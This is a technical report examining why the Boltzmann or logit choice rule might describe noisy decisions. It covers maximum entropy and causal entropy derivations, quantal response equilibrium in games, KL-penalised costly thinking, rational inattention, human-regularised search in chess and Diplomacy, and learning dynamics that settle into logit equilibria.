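*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* states the constraint as a shortfall ε from the best available reward. The agent in the example has an ε of about 0.365 at λ = 1, and a larger ε always means a smaller λ. The paper presents this as a model of satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, and concludes that satisficing and Boltzmann choice are equivalent. That conclusion seems too strong, because Simon's satisficer applies her standard to each option, while the derivation applies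 it to the average. In the example, someone who accepts anything worth at least 2 never takes the action worth 0. If we know only her standard, the greatest-entropy policy chooses each of the other two actions half the time, for an average of 2.5. The Boltzmann policy with the same average takes the action worth 0 about 7 percent of the time.

### Why an observer might want this prediction

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the distribution of greatest entropy also minimises the worst-case expected log loss over all the distributions that fit the data. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what happened, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

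If the observer predicts a Boltzmann policy, the log loss when the agent takes action a is log Z − λr(a), where Z is the sum of exp(λr) over all actions. This loss is linear in the reward, so the expected loss is log Z − λR for every policy whose average reward is R. In the example it is 0.714, whichever row of the table describes the agent. Any other prediction would have an expected loss above 0.714 if the agent followed the Boltzmann policy, because expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. An observer who predicted the first row would have an infinite loss the first time the agent took the worst action, which is the zero-likelihood problem again.

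This is a good reason for an ignorant observer to use the formula, but it is not evidence that people choose that way. Wolpert and colleagues accept this, writing that their derivation rests on requirements for good prediction and not on a model of human behaviour. They propose adding experimental findings as further constraints. A bad fit, such as the one at the start of the six-move centipede game, would then show only that the observer had left something out. This makes the view hard to refute, but the formula loses its special status as soon as we know more than an average.

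Which average the observer knows matters just as much. If the observer knows the average logarithm of the reward instead of the average reward, the same steps give the power rule, in which probabilities are proportional to the reward raised to the power λ. This rule fitted the longer centipede game much better than the Boltzmann formula. We therefore can't use maximum entropy alone to choose between the two rules.

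The answer also depends on how the observer lists the actions. Suppose there are two equivalent ways of getting the reward of 2 and we count them as separate actions. With the average still at 2.635, λ rises to 1.37 and the probability of the best action falls from 0.71 to 0.66, though nothing about the agent has changed.

The derivation also gives a λ for one decision but no reason to use it for the next. It would be natural to hold the shortfall ε fixed instead, but this can be impossible. An agent who loses 0.365 on average when the actions are worth 3, 2 and 0 can't lose that much when they are worth 3, 2.9 and 2.8, since even the worst choice then loses only 0.2. Wolpert encounters this problem in *Statistical prediction of the outcome of a game*, because each player's payoffs change with the others' behaviour. He holds λ fixed and lets the shortfall vary. This works mathematically,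 but it assumes that people keep the same λ across decisions, which doesn't follow from knowing their average shortfall in one.

### Maximum causal entropy

Maximising the entropy of the whole path of states and actions, the obvious extension to choices that unfold over time, gives misleading predictions when the environment is random. Suppose an agent either stays at home or travels to one of two towns, chosen by a coin toss, and all three outcomes are equally good. Entropy is greatest when each of the three possible paths has probability 1/3, so the observer would predict that the agent travels two times out of three, only because the coin toss adds entropy.

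Brian Ziebart's principle of maximum causal entropy removes the coin from the calculation. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of the agent's action at each step, given what the agent knows at that point, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. In the example, the principle gives even odds of staying and travelling. It is also easier to work with. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) notes that maximising causal entropy in a Markov decision process is a convex problem, so it has no inferior local solutions, while maximising the entropy of the path is not convex.

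Ziebart developed the principle for IRL, where the observer doesn't know the reward, let alone its average. The observer instead measures averages of visible features of the behaviour, such as how many kilometres of motorway a driver uses per trip. Each feature gets its own multiplier, and these multipliers become the weights of the features in the inferred reward. This is a better starting point than the textbook derivation, because an observer can actually measure such averages. (The weights absorb λ, so these papers usually set it to 1.)

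With known rewards, we can compute the policy of greatest causal entropy by working backwards from the end, using the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_a \exp(\lambda\, Q(s,a))$$

Here γ is the discount factor, s' is the next state and V(s) is the soft value of state s. The agent takes action a with probability exp(λ(Q(s,a) − V(s))). The soft value is the average Q-value under the Boltzmann policy plus the policy's entropy divided by λ, whereas an ordinary Bellman equation sets V(s) to the largest Q-value. Because of the entropy term, a state is worth more if it allows random choice later.

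The difference shows up in the earlier example of an agent who can take 1.9 now or move on to a choice between 2 and 0, with λ = 1. The probability of moving on was 0.52 for an agent who expects to choose perfectly later and 0.47 for one who allows for her own noise. The soft value of moving on is log(e² + 1), or about 2.13, which is more than the agent could earn by moving on. It gives a probability of 0.56. In this case, the soft Bellman equation reproduces a Boltzmann choice among three complete paths worth 1.9, 2 and 0, two of which begin with moving on.

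Each of the three policies is called a Boltzmann policy somewhere in the literature. Skalse and Abate treat the softmax over optimal Q-values and the maximum causal entropy policy as different models of behaviour. Only the maximum causal entropy policy has the greatest causal entropy for the total reward it earns. The two policies converge as λ grows, but they can differ greatly when λ is small and there are many actions. With λ = 1 and ten actions each worth 2, the soft value is 4.3, which is 2.3 more than any of the actions is worth. In *Non-cooperative Multi-agent Systems with Exploring Agents*, Etesami and Straehle (2020) regard this excess as a bias and replace the soft value with the average Q-value in their own model.

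One benefit of the excess is that, under maximum causal entropy, dividing a choice among three equally good actions into two steps leaves their probabilities at 1/3 each, because the soft value of the second step counts both of the actions it contains. In agent quantal response equilibrium, the same division changes the probabilities. The two views therefore make different predictions, and the experiments that McKelvey and Palfrey cite on this point favour agent quantal response equilibrium.

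### One distribution for all the players

The derivation for a single agent suggests an obvious approach to games. Treat the combination of everyone's actions as one uncertain outcome, constrain each player's expected reward, and maximise the entropy of the joint distribution. With one multiplier per player, the same steps as before give

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i(a_1, \dots, a_n)\Big)$$

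This is a Boltzmann distribution over outcomes for a single agent whose reward is a weighted sum of all the players' rewards, so the players behave as if they shared a goal.

In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. With both multipliers at 1, each player cooperates 88 percent of the time under the joint distribution. In logit QRE with λ = 1, each cooperates only 27 percent of the time, because defecting yields 1 more whatever the other player does. As the multipliers and λ increase, the joint distribution approaches certain cooperation, while QRE approaches certain defection.

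The joint distribution is a sensible inference from the premise that the players earn 2.76 each on average, since they could hardly earn that much without cooperating most of the time. The problem comes from reading λ as a measure of rationality. Two selfish and perfectly rational players would always defect and earn 1 each, which is less than the 2 they would get from random play. To match an average of 1, the multipliers must go to minus infinity, the value that a lone agent gets for always choosing the worst action. In a game, a player's reward depends so much on what the others do that it is a poor guide to how well she chooses.

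Constant-sum games show the problem most clearly. The players' rewards always add up to the same amount, so if everyone has the same λ, whatever its value, every outcome has the same exponent and the joint distribution is uniform. Suppose one player decides whether to keep 3 or 1 of 4 dollars, and the other gets the rest. The formula predicts that she keeps 3 only half the time, because it gives the other player's reward as much weight as hers, even though only she decides. Under her own Boltzmann policy with λ = 1, she would keep 3 dollars 88 percent of the time.

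The joint distribution makes more sense if the players actually cooperate. Bergerson describes a study that applied maximum entropy methods to a simulated game in which two people balance a ball on a beam. A version that combined the players' costs into one shared cost handled noisy measurements better than versions that assumed a Nash equilibrium.

Even with a shared goal, though, the players need some way to coordinate. The two drivers from the previous section each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road. With both multipliers at 1, the joint distribution has them on the same side 88 percent of the time, although each driver chooses left and right equally often. Drivers who obey the same signal might behave this way, but two strangers who choose independently and at even odds will match only half the time. *Distributed Constrained Optimization with Semicoordinate Transformations*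 (2008) likens games between boundedly rational players to a mean-field approximation of a Boltzmann distribution from physics. Such an approximation treats parts that vary together as if they were independent, with each responding to the average behaviour of the rest.

### One player at a time

Wolpert and colleagues avoid the joint distribution and note in passing that it is difficult to choose suitable constraints for it. They suppose that a machine selects the other players' actions with fixed probabilities. The remaining player then faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty, and if we know her average reward, maximum entropy gives her a Boltzmann policy. According to utility theory, she cares only about her expected reward, so she should choose the same way if people produced those probabilities. Applying this to every player at once gives the equations of logit QRE, with a separate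 λ for each player.

Maximising each player's entropy separately removes the shared goal, and it yields the 27 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and the 88 percent in the dollar game. But it departs from the original principle, which was to choose the greatest entropy consistent with what we know about the whole game. Each maximisation takes the other players' actual policies as given, though the observer doesn't know them and is trying to predict them too. Separate maximisations also aren't guaranteed to give the greatest entropy for the game as a whole.

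Wolpert makes this point precise in *Statistical prediction of the outcome of a game*. He distinguishes the randomness in a player's choices from the observer's uncertainty about how random those choices are. The observer first assumes that policies with higher entropy are more probable, then keeps only the combinations of policies in which each player earns what a Boltzmann response to the others would earn. A player may earn that amount with a policy that isn't Boltzmann, as the table for the actions worth 3, 2 and 0 shows.

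For one player in a fixed environment, the most probable policy is exactly the Boltzmann policy. With several players who respond to one another, Wolpert finds that quantal response equilibria (QRE) only approximate the most probable combinations of policies, and he derives conditions under which the approximation is good. It is inexact because a change in one player's policy alters the payoffs that the others face, and therefore the amounts they must earn. Maximum entropy thus supports logit QRE less firmly than it supports the Boltzmann policy of a single agent.

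Wolpert doesn't regard this as a defect, since he thinks that people almost never use exactly logit strategies and that enough data would rule out every QRE in most games. His method gives a positive probability density to many combinations of policies besides QREs. This adds little when each player has only two actions, as in Ochs's experiment, because the average reward then fixes a player's probabilities unless both actions are equally good.

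### Markov games

The shared goal can return unnoticed when play continues over time. Etesami and Straehle maximise the causal entropy of all the players' actions together in a Markov game, while requiring each player's average features to match the observed ones. They state that the solution is a separate Boltzmann policy for each player, computed from a soft Bellman equation that contains only that player's rewards. Their proof doesn't establish this, because the condition it derives for an optimum contains everyone's rewards and everyone's later entropy, and the stated solution drops the other players' terms.

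A small example shows the effect of those terms. One player opens or closes a gate, and his payoff is the same either way. If he opens it, a second player chooses between actions worth 2 and 0. If he closes it, she chooses between two actions worth 0. With λ = 1, he opens the gate half the time under the stated solution, because only his own payoff affects his choice. Under the policies that maximise the combined objective, he opens it 81 percent of the time, because her soft value counts as much as his. In Etesami and Straehle's set-up, players affect one another only through the next state, so the two solutions will generally agree only if the players don't interact.

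Etesami and Straehle also show that their own model, which uses average Q-values, has a unique solution if no reward exceeds (1 − γ)²/(2γMλ) in size, where M is the number of players. For two players with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, this limit is about 0.003 per step, and the odds between any two actions are then at most about 1.06 to one. They argue that the condition isn't restrictive because we can always scale the rewards down. But scaling rewards down has the same effect as lowering λ, so the guarantee covers only players who choose almost at random.

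Zero-sum games need no such limit. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) studies zero-sum Markov games in which the first player maximises the payoff plus 1/λ times her own entropy, and the second minimises the payoff minus 1/λ times his own. These games have exactly one QRE. It is not uniform in general, whereas the joint distribution with equal multipliers would be uniform in every one-shot zero-sum game.

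### Limiting regret instead of reward

Another fix keeps the joint distribution but changes the constraints. A player's reward is a poor measure of how well she chooses, so we can instead constrain her regret, which is how much more reward she would have received by acting differently while the others' actions stayed the same.

If nobody can gain on average by departing from what the distribution tells them to do, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. We can picture a traffic light that picks a combination of actions at random and shows each player only their own part. The equilibrium condition is that every player does best to obey. For player i, each action a and each alternative b, this requires

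$$\sum_{a_{-i}} P(a, a_{-i})\,\big(r_i(b, a_{-i}) - r_i(a, a_{-i})\big) \le 0$$

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everybody else. These conditions are linear in P, so exactly one of the distributions that satisfy them has the greatest entropy. This is the maximum entropy correlated equilibrium, which Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade introduced. Its probabilities are still exponential, but the exponent is now a weighted sum of regrets with a minus sign. No player's reward enters except through the player's own possible gains from switching, so the shared goal disappears. In the dollar game, the player with the choice always keeps 3.

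Unfortunately, requiring a correlated equilibrium also removes the noise in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating always carries a regret of 1, so the only correlated equilibrium has both players defecting with certainty. Any observed cooperation then has a likelihood of zero, and the Boltzmann policy was supposed to prevent such zeros.

The approach also does badly on Ochs's matching pennies game. Let UL be the probability of Up and Left together, with UR, DL and DR defined similarly. With the payoffs given earlier, Row obeys only if UR ≤ 4UL and 4DL ≤ DR, and Column obeys only if UL ≤ DL and DR ≤ UR. Together these give UR ≤ 4UL ≤ 4DL ≤ DR ≤ UR, so all the terms must be equal. The only solution has Up at 50 percent and Left at 20 percent, which is the Nash equilibrium. Because there is only one solution, entropy can't affect the prediction, which misses the observed frequencies in the third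 block by the same 10 points or so.

To restore the noise, we have to allow some regret. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma may have an average regret of up to 0.27, each cooperates independently 27 percent of the time under the maximum-entropy distribution, as in logit QRE with λ = 1. In other games, the maximum-entropy distribution can differ from logit QRE because it allows the players' actions to be correlated.

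This leaves open how much regret to allow. *Computational Rationalization* (2011), by Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, sets the limit from the players' own behaviour. The observer has seen people play but doesn't know their rewards. The method requires that, whatever those rewards are, the predicted behaviour has no more regret than the observed behaviour. The observed behaviour automatically meets this condition, so a solution always exists, even if the players made mistakes. In general infinitely many distributions meet it, and the method uses maximum entropy to choose among them. *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (2019) reports that researchers have since applied causal entropy to correlated equilibria in Markov games. It also notes that a player who maximises causal entropy without any constraint plays at random, whatever has happened so far.

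## The view that thinking has a cost

An agent may have a reason to follow a Boltzmann policy if thinking has a cost, whereas maximum entropy only gives an observer a reason to predict one. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that would probably be eaten before it had compared every escape route. In their model, an agent starts with a default policy, which describes what it would do without deliberating, and incurs a cost for departing from it. Its best policy is then a Boltzmann policy weighted by the default.

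### A price on departing from habit

Write π₀(a) for the default probability of action a. Ortega and Braun measure the distance between a policy π and the default by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The agent maximises its expected reward minus 1/λ times the divergence, so each additional unit of divergence offsets 1/λ units of expected reward.

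To find the best policy, consider the candidate

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\exp(\lambda\, r(a))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\exp(\lambda\, r(b))$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = (1/λ)(log Z + log(π\*(a)/π₀(a))). If we substitute this for the reward, the agent's objective becomes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \frac{1}{\lambda} D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z - \frac{1}{\lambda} D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

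The agent can't change log Z, so it does best by making the last divergence zero, which means following π\*.

Take the agent whose actions are worth 3, 2 and 0, and suppose that out of habit she would take them with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Her best policy depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Worth 3 | Worth 2 | Worth 0 | Average reward | Divergence from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0 |
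| 1 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 2.23 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.0001 | 2.71 | 1.11 |

At λ = 1 her habitual action is still more likely than the best one, which a plain Boltzmann policy would choose 71 percent of the time. Her average reward is 2.23, and subtracting 0.14 for thinking leaves 2.08 (calculated from unrounded values). Keeping to her habits would leave her 1.90. Always taking the best action would leave only 0.70, because she takes it one time in ten by habit, and the deduction for making it certain is log 10, or 2.30. The best action becomes her most likely choice only when λ exceeds log 8, about 2.08.

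If the default is uniform, π₀ cancels from the formula and leaves the plain Boltzmann policy. The divergence then equals a constant minus the entropy, so the mathematics is the same as for maximum entropy, but the entropy now represents effort the agent saves. Ortega and Braun therefore treat quantal response equilibrium as the special case in which every player has a uniform default.

The default also removes an oddity of the soft Bellman equation, in which a choice among ten actions each worth 2 had a value of 4.3 at λ = 1. With a KL penalty, the value of a choice is (1/λ) log Z, which is 2 in this case and always lies between the average reward under the default and the best available reward.

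An observer who ignores the default can infer badly wrong rewards. Someone who assumed λ = 1 and a uniform default would conclude from the second row of the table that the habitual action is worth 1.08 more than the best one, when it is worth 1 less. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) cites Ortega and Braun to justify modelling people as Boltzmann-rational, but Cundy and Filan worry about errors of this sort. A person crossing a city might consider only walking and taking a taxi, because both have worked before, and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. If she takes a taxi, an observer shouldn't infer that she likes sitting in taxis.

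### Why the cost is logarithmic

Ortega and Braun derive the cost from assumptions about narrowing down a set of possibilities. They assume that the cost depends only on how probable the remaining possibilities were, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that it costs more to reach something less probable. Only a cost proportional to −log p meets these assumptions. The work needed to compress a single gas molecule into a fraction p of its box is also proportional to −log p, which is why their title mentions thermodynamics.

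These assumptions leave out how hard it is to discover which action is better. The cost is the same for an agent who can read the rewards off a label as for one who has to calculate them for an hour, if both change their probabilities by the same amount. We could give the two tasks different values of λ, but the theory doesn't determine those values.

This view also faces an infinite regress. An agent who had to calculate π\* would face a harder problem than finding the best action, and would presumably need to limit that calculation too. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent examines options at random until its resources run out, then takes the best one found, without reasoning about its limits. An observer can describe the result with a Boltzmann policy in which λ corresponds to the number of options examined.

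This reply deals with the regress, but random search doesn't exactly reproduce the formula. If the agent in the example examines three options drawn from her default, she ends up with the best action 27 percent of the time and the second-best 73 percent, close to the row for λ = 1. But random search depends only on the order of the rewards. If the second-best action were worth 2.99 instead of 2, she would choose as before, whereas the formula would cut the probability of the best action from 0.25 to 0.11 because the choice would matter so little. Ortega and Braun prove that the two rules converge as the number of options examined grows. By then, however, both rules select the best action almost every time, so the result helps little in understanding imperfect choice.

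### Paying to learn the payoffs

Economists have a related theory called rational inattention, in which the agent is unsure of the payoffs and must decide how much to find out. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, let the agent choose any questions it likes before acting. The cost is 1/λ times the expected reduction in the entropy of its beliefs, which is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions if it asks them efficiently. When the true payoffs are r, the agent's best strategy is to choose action a with probability

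$$P(a \mid r) = \frac{\bar P(a)\exp(\lambda\, r(a))}{\sum_b \bar P(b)\exp(\lambda\, r(b))}$$

where P̄(a) is the probability of choosing a before the agent learns anything, averaged over all the payoffs it considers possible. P̄ does the same job as Ortega and Braun's default policy, but it comes out of the agent's own optimisation, so the modeller doesn't have to assume it. An action that looks unpromising in advance has a low P̄, and the agent will often overlook it even when it is good. If all the actions look alike beforehand, P̄ is uniform and the plain Boltzmann formula follows.

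Rational inattention avoids an objection to independence of irrelevant alternatives that Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose a commuter can take a train worth 0.5 or a bus that is equally likely to be fast, worth 1, or slow, worth 0. With λ = 1, she takes the bus 62 percent of the time when it is fast, under both rational inattention and the plain formula. Then a second bus in another colour starts running, and she knows it is just as fast or slow as the first. The second bus counts as a new action in the plain formula, so her probability of taking some bus when both are fast rises to 77 percent. It stays at 62 percent under rational inattention because she ignores the duplicate.

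Under rational inattention, adding an action can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which McKelvey and Palfrey's random errors rule out for a lone agent. The new action may give the agent a reason to gather information, and that information may reveal that the existing action is better than it looked.

Like Wolpert and colleagues, Matějka and McKay object that nobody has justified the Gumbel distribution. Their own derivation has a similar weakness because, as they acknowledge, it depends crucially on measuring information by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given set of prior beliefs, other measures of information cost can make rationally inattentive choices match any model in which people add random errors to payoffs, including models with normally distributed errors. Costly thinking therefore explains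 why choices are noisy, but it leads to the exponential form only if the cost is of one particular kind.

### Players with different costs

People differ in how easily they think through a problem. To model this in a game, we can give each player i a separate default and a separate λᵢ, and let each respond to the expected payoffs created by the others' actual policies:

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \pi_{0,i}(a)\exp(\lambda_i\, r_i(a))$$

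With uniform defaults and a common λ, these are the equations of logit QRE. When the players' values of λ differ, each player's behaviour depends on the other's costs as well. In the matching pennies game between Row and Column, with uniform defaults, the solutions are:

| Row's λ | Column's λ | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

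A more careful Column plays Left less often, which makes Up worth less to Row. Row therefore plays Up less often, even though Row's own cost of thinking hasn't changed.

Some models limit the divergence instead of penalizing it. In *Coordination of Bounded Rational Drones through Informed Prior Policy*, Pushp, Xu and Liu (2023) give each drone in a group its own default policy and its own limit on how far it can depart from that policy. They found that drones with well-informed defaults also helped the others in their group navigate efficiently.

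For a single decision, any binding limit on thinking is equivalent to some cost per unit of thinking, but the two have different effects when the stakes change. If all the rewards double, an agent for whom thinking has a cost will think more and choose better, while an agent already at its limit can't think more, so its choices stay the same. With two actions and a uniform default, the agent at its limit makes the wrong choice equally often whether the mistake loses a cent or a thousand dollars. Thinking must therefore have a cost, not just a limit, to produce the central feature of a Boltzmann policy, which is that larger mistakes are rarer.

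Agent-based models, which simulate markets from the behaviour of individual agents, may have too many agents to fit a λ for each. In *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Evans and Ganesh (2024) assume that processing costs (1/λ) follow a normal distribution, and fit only its mean and spread. They train one neural network that takes an agent's processing cost as an input, so the same network can play both careful and careless traders. The agents learn by playing against one another, so they can adapt to each other's mistakes.

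In one test, Evans and Ganesh used a laboratory experiment on supply chains. Two retailers each want 50 units from a supplier that has only 90, and the supplier divides the stock in proportion to what they request. A retailer therefore does best by requesting 25 percent more than the other, up to the maximum of 100, and in the Nash equilibrium both request 100. The 30 students in the experiment mostly requested between 60 and 80. Evans and Ganesh's model reproduced the distribution of requests with an error of 0.02 on data they hadn't used for fitting. The Nash equilibrium and a standard learning algorithm, which learned to request 100, both had an error of 0.33.

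This is a large improvement, but the two competitors are weak because neither allows for noise in people's choices. A comparison with logit QRE with a single λ would be a harder test. Evans and Ganesh report that the best fit always had some spread in costs, but a model with an adjustable spread can't fit the calibration data worse than one without it.

### Habits learned from human games

The supply chain model used a uniform default. In board games, researchers can instead learn a realistic default by training a neural network to imitate recorded human play. Such networks predict human moves well but play worse than the people they imitate, especially when those people are strong. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combined imitation with search, which looks ahead for good moves. The method penalised the search for straying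 from the imitated policy.

The chess experiments used existing networks, each trained on about 10 million games between players of similar strength. Adding search raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 51.1 to 51.3 percent for players rated around 1100, from 52.4 to 52.9 percent around 1500, and from 53.2 to 54.3 percent around 1900. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. These gains in accuracy are small, but some versions that predicted people better also won more than 90 percent of their games against the network alone.

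No-press Diplomacy was a harder test, because it mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players fight for 34 supply centres. They give their orders simultaneously and can't send messages, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. An earlier program, DORA, had learned the game without human data. It did very well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like opponents, and it predicted only 29.1 percent of people's orders.

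Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL-hedge, considers up to 30 likely actions for each player and searches for an equilibrium in which every player incurs a KL penalty for departing from human habits. At λ = 10, it predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. At λ = 1,000, where the penalty is weak, it still beat search without a penalty by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in predictive accuracy.

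*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then allowed for players of different types. While its program, Diplodocus, plans a move, it repeatedly draws a λ for each player from a distribution that represents uncertainty about how closely that player follows human habits. When it chooses its actual move, Diplodocus uses a high λ, because its opponents don't know its type. Mixing types also makes unlikely actions more common than any single exponential would. This could help with data such as the centipede game's, where one λ couldn't fit both small and large mistakes.

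Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. In each game, one version played with six anonymous humans. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in a rating that accounted for the opposition. Evans and Ganesh later cited Jacob and colleagues' penalty as a precedent for their market model. The penalty is also widespread outside games. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) describes the KL version as the most common in practice and notes that developers use it when training language models on human feedback.

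The Diplomacy results are weaker evidence about how people think than they seem. The tournament showed that Diplodocus was good at beating people, which doesn't require an exact model of them. When Jacob and colleagues tested prediction directly, search didn't clearly improve on imitation in Diplomacy, so habit alone explained people's moves about as well as habit plus costly thinking. The chess and Go results are more favourable, but they don't specifically support the exponential. The search method used in those games approximates a penalty with the two policies swapped, D(π₀‖π), which leads to a different formula. Jacob and colleagues remark that the exact form of the penalty hadn't mattered much for their purposes.

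### Is the cost measured or fitted?

A sceptic could say that "processing cost" is just a new name for noise. Pitis points out that none of the axiomatic derivations of the Boltzmann policy determines λ. Evans and Ganesh chose their distribution of costs by trying many values and keeping those that fitted best. They regard it as an advantage that their approach doesn't require understanding the psychology behind the costs.

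An unrestricted default makes this worse. Given any choice probabilities p(a) in a single decision, a default proportional to p(a) exp(−λ r(a)) fits them perfectly, whatever the rewards and λ. For example, in Evans and Ganesh's second experiment, students playing firms in a simulated market chose round numbers such as 15, 20 and 25 far more often than the payoffs could explain. A default that favours round numbers reproduces these peaks, but Evans and Ganesh left it out of their comparison of models because they had introduced it after seeing the data.

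The work on board games partly answers the objection, because the default comes from one set of games and the test from another. Chess also provides measures of thinking that don't depend on the model. The best weight on habit appeared to fall as players' ratings rose, as expected if stronger players find it easier to plan.

Time pressure is a more direct test, since having less time should raise the cost of thinking. Jacob and colleagues report that search improved predictions more in games with longer time limits. They also note that the strongest imitation network, which doesn't look ahead, fell clearly short of the players it imitated except in bullet chess, where players have so little time that they must rely on intuition. Both findings suggest that people depart further from habit when they have time to think.

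The bullet games also help distinguish this view from McKelvey and Palfrey's. If time pressure only made players misjudge payoffs more, their choices should get closer to uniformly random over the legal moves, which would be terrible chess. If it makes departing from habit harder, their choices should approach their default, which for an experienced player is fairly good. The strength of pure imitation in bullet chess fits the second prediction better. A firmer test would hold the rewards and the estimated default fixed, vary only the time available, and check whether changes in λ alone could explain the choices.

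## The view that agents settle into noisy responses to one another

In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), everyone responds to everyone else's true probabilities, but players in a laboratory can't see those probabilities and presumably don't solve simultaneous equations to find them. A fourth view of the Boltzmann policy is that each player instead keeps making noisy responses to something she can observe, and the model's prediction is the pattern in which this process settles. The pattern depends on what players observe. The process often leads to logit QRE if they respond to the record of past play or to their own past payoffs, but it can settle into a different pattern if they take turns responding to each other's current actions.

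### Responding to the record of past play

Fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, is the oldest model of this kind. Each player assumes that the others will keep choosing actions with the same frequencies as in the past, and takes the best action against those frequencies. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) point out in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* that a tiny change in beliefs can switch the best action, so behaviour never settles at an equilibrium that requires players to randomise, even if their beliefs do.

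Fudenberg and Kreps removed these jumps in 1993 with smooth (or stochastic) fictitious play, which adds random shocks to the payoffs in every round, as Harsanyi had done. If the shocks have a Gumbel distribution, each player makes a Boltzmann response to the other's past frequencies. In the matching pennies game between Row and Column, Row counts the share q of earlier rounds in which Column played Left, values Up at 4q and Down at 1 − q, and uses the Boltzmann formula to turn these values into choice probabilities. Column does the same with Row's past choices. If the frequencies settle, each player is responding to the other's true probabilities, so they are in a logit QRE without solving any equations.

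Averaging over the past helps play to settle. When Row and Column responded only to each other's latest probabilities, play at λ = 3 jumped back and forth. Under smooth fictitious play, the hundredth round can change the averages by at most one percentage point, so players can't overreact like this. The frequencies converge to the QRE, as Fudenberg and Kreps proved for games with two players and two actions. Compte suggests that λ stops rising in this game when play is about to become unstable. This therefore seems to require players who give recent rounds a lot of weight.

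Hofbauer and Sandholm extended the result to several classes of games with any number of actions, including two-player zero-sum games and supermodular games, in which higher actions by others make a player want to choose a higher action too. They stress that play doesn't converge in every game. A known exception is Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies, in which player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Suppose each player gets 1 for success and 0 for failure. The only QRE at any λ has everyone choosing evenly between the two actions. But linearising the learning process around this point (a calculation done for this report) shows that it is stable only for λ below 4. Players with a higher λ respond to one another so strongly that their choices keep cycling.

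Smooth fictitious play also gives no special support to the exponential. Hofbauer and Sandholm's convergence proofs work for normally distributed shocks as well as Gumbel ones, because they show that any such random errors produce the same choices as some cost on the player's probabilities. In a separate result, however, they show that among rules that make each action's probability proportional to some increasing function of its own payoff, only the Boltzmann formula can come from random errors added to payoffs, or from a cost on probabilities of the kind they consider. But any rule of this proportional form already satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so anyone who doubts that property has no reason to accept the conclusion.

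### Learning from payoffs alone

In smooth Q-learning, an agent doesn't need to know the payoffs of the game or watch what the others do, as it would in fictitious play. It keeps a score for each action and, after taking an action, moves that action's score a fraction α of the way towards the reward it received. With α = 0.1, the action's latest reward has a weight of 10 percent in its score, the one before it 9 percent, and the one before that 8.1 percent. The agent chooses its next action by the Boltzmann formula, using the scores as rewards.

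Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, study a continuous-time version. They suppose that agents take many actions between changes of policy, so that luck averages out. If p(a) is an agent's probability of taking action a, r(a) is the expected reward of a against the others' current policies, and r̄ is the agent's average reward, then

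$$\frac{dp(a)}{dt} = p(a)\Big[r(a) - \bar r - \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\log p(a) - \sum_b p(b)\log p(b)\Big)\Big]$$

The term r(a) − r̄ makes actions with above-average rewards more common, and on its own it would give the replicator equation of evolutionary biology. The logarithmic term pushes the agent back towards uniform choice, more strongly when λ is low. The two terms balance when r(a) − (1/λ) log p(a) is the same for every action, so that p(a) is proportional to exp(λ r(a)). If this holds for every agent, the agents are in a logit QRE. In any game, the logit QREs are therefore exactly the points at which Q-learners who take every action with positive probability would stop changing their policies.

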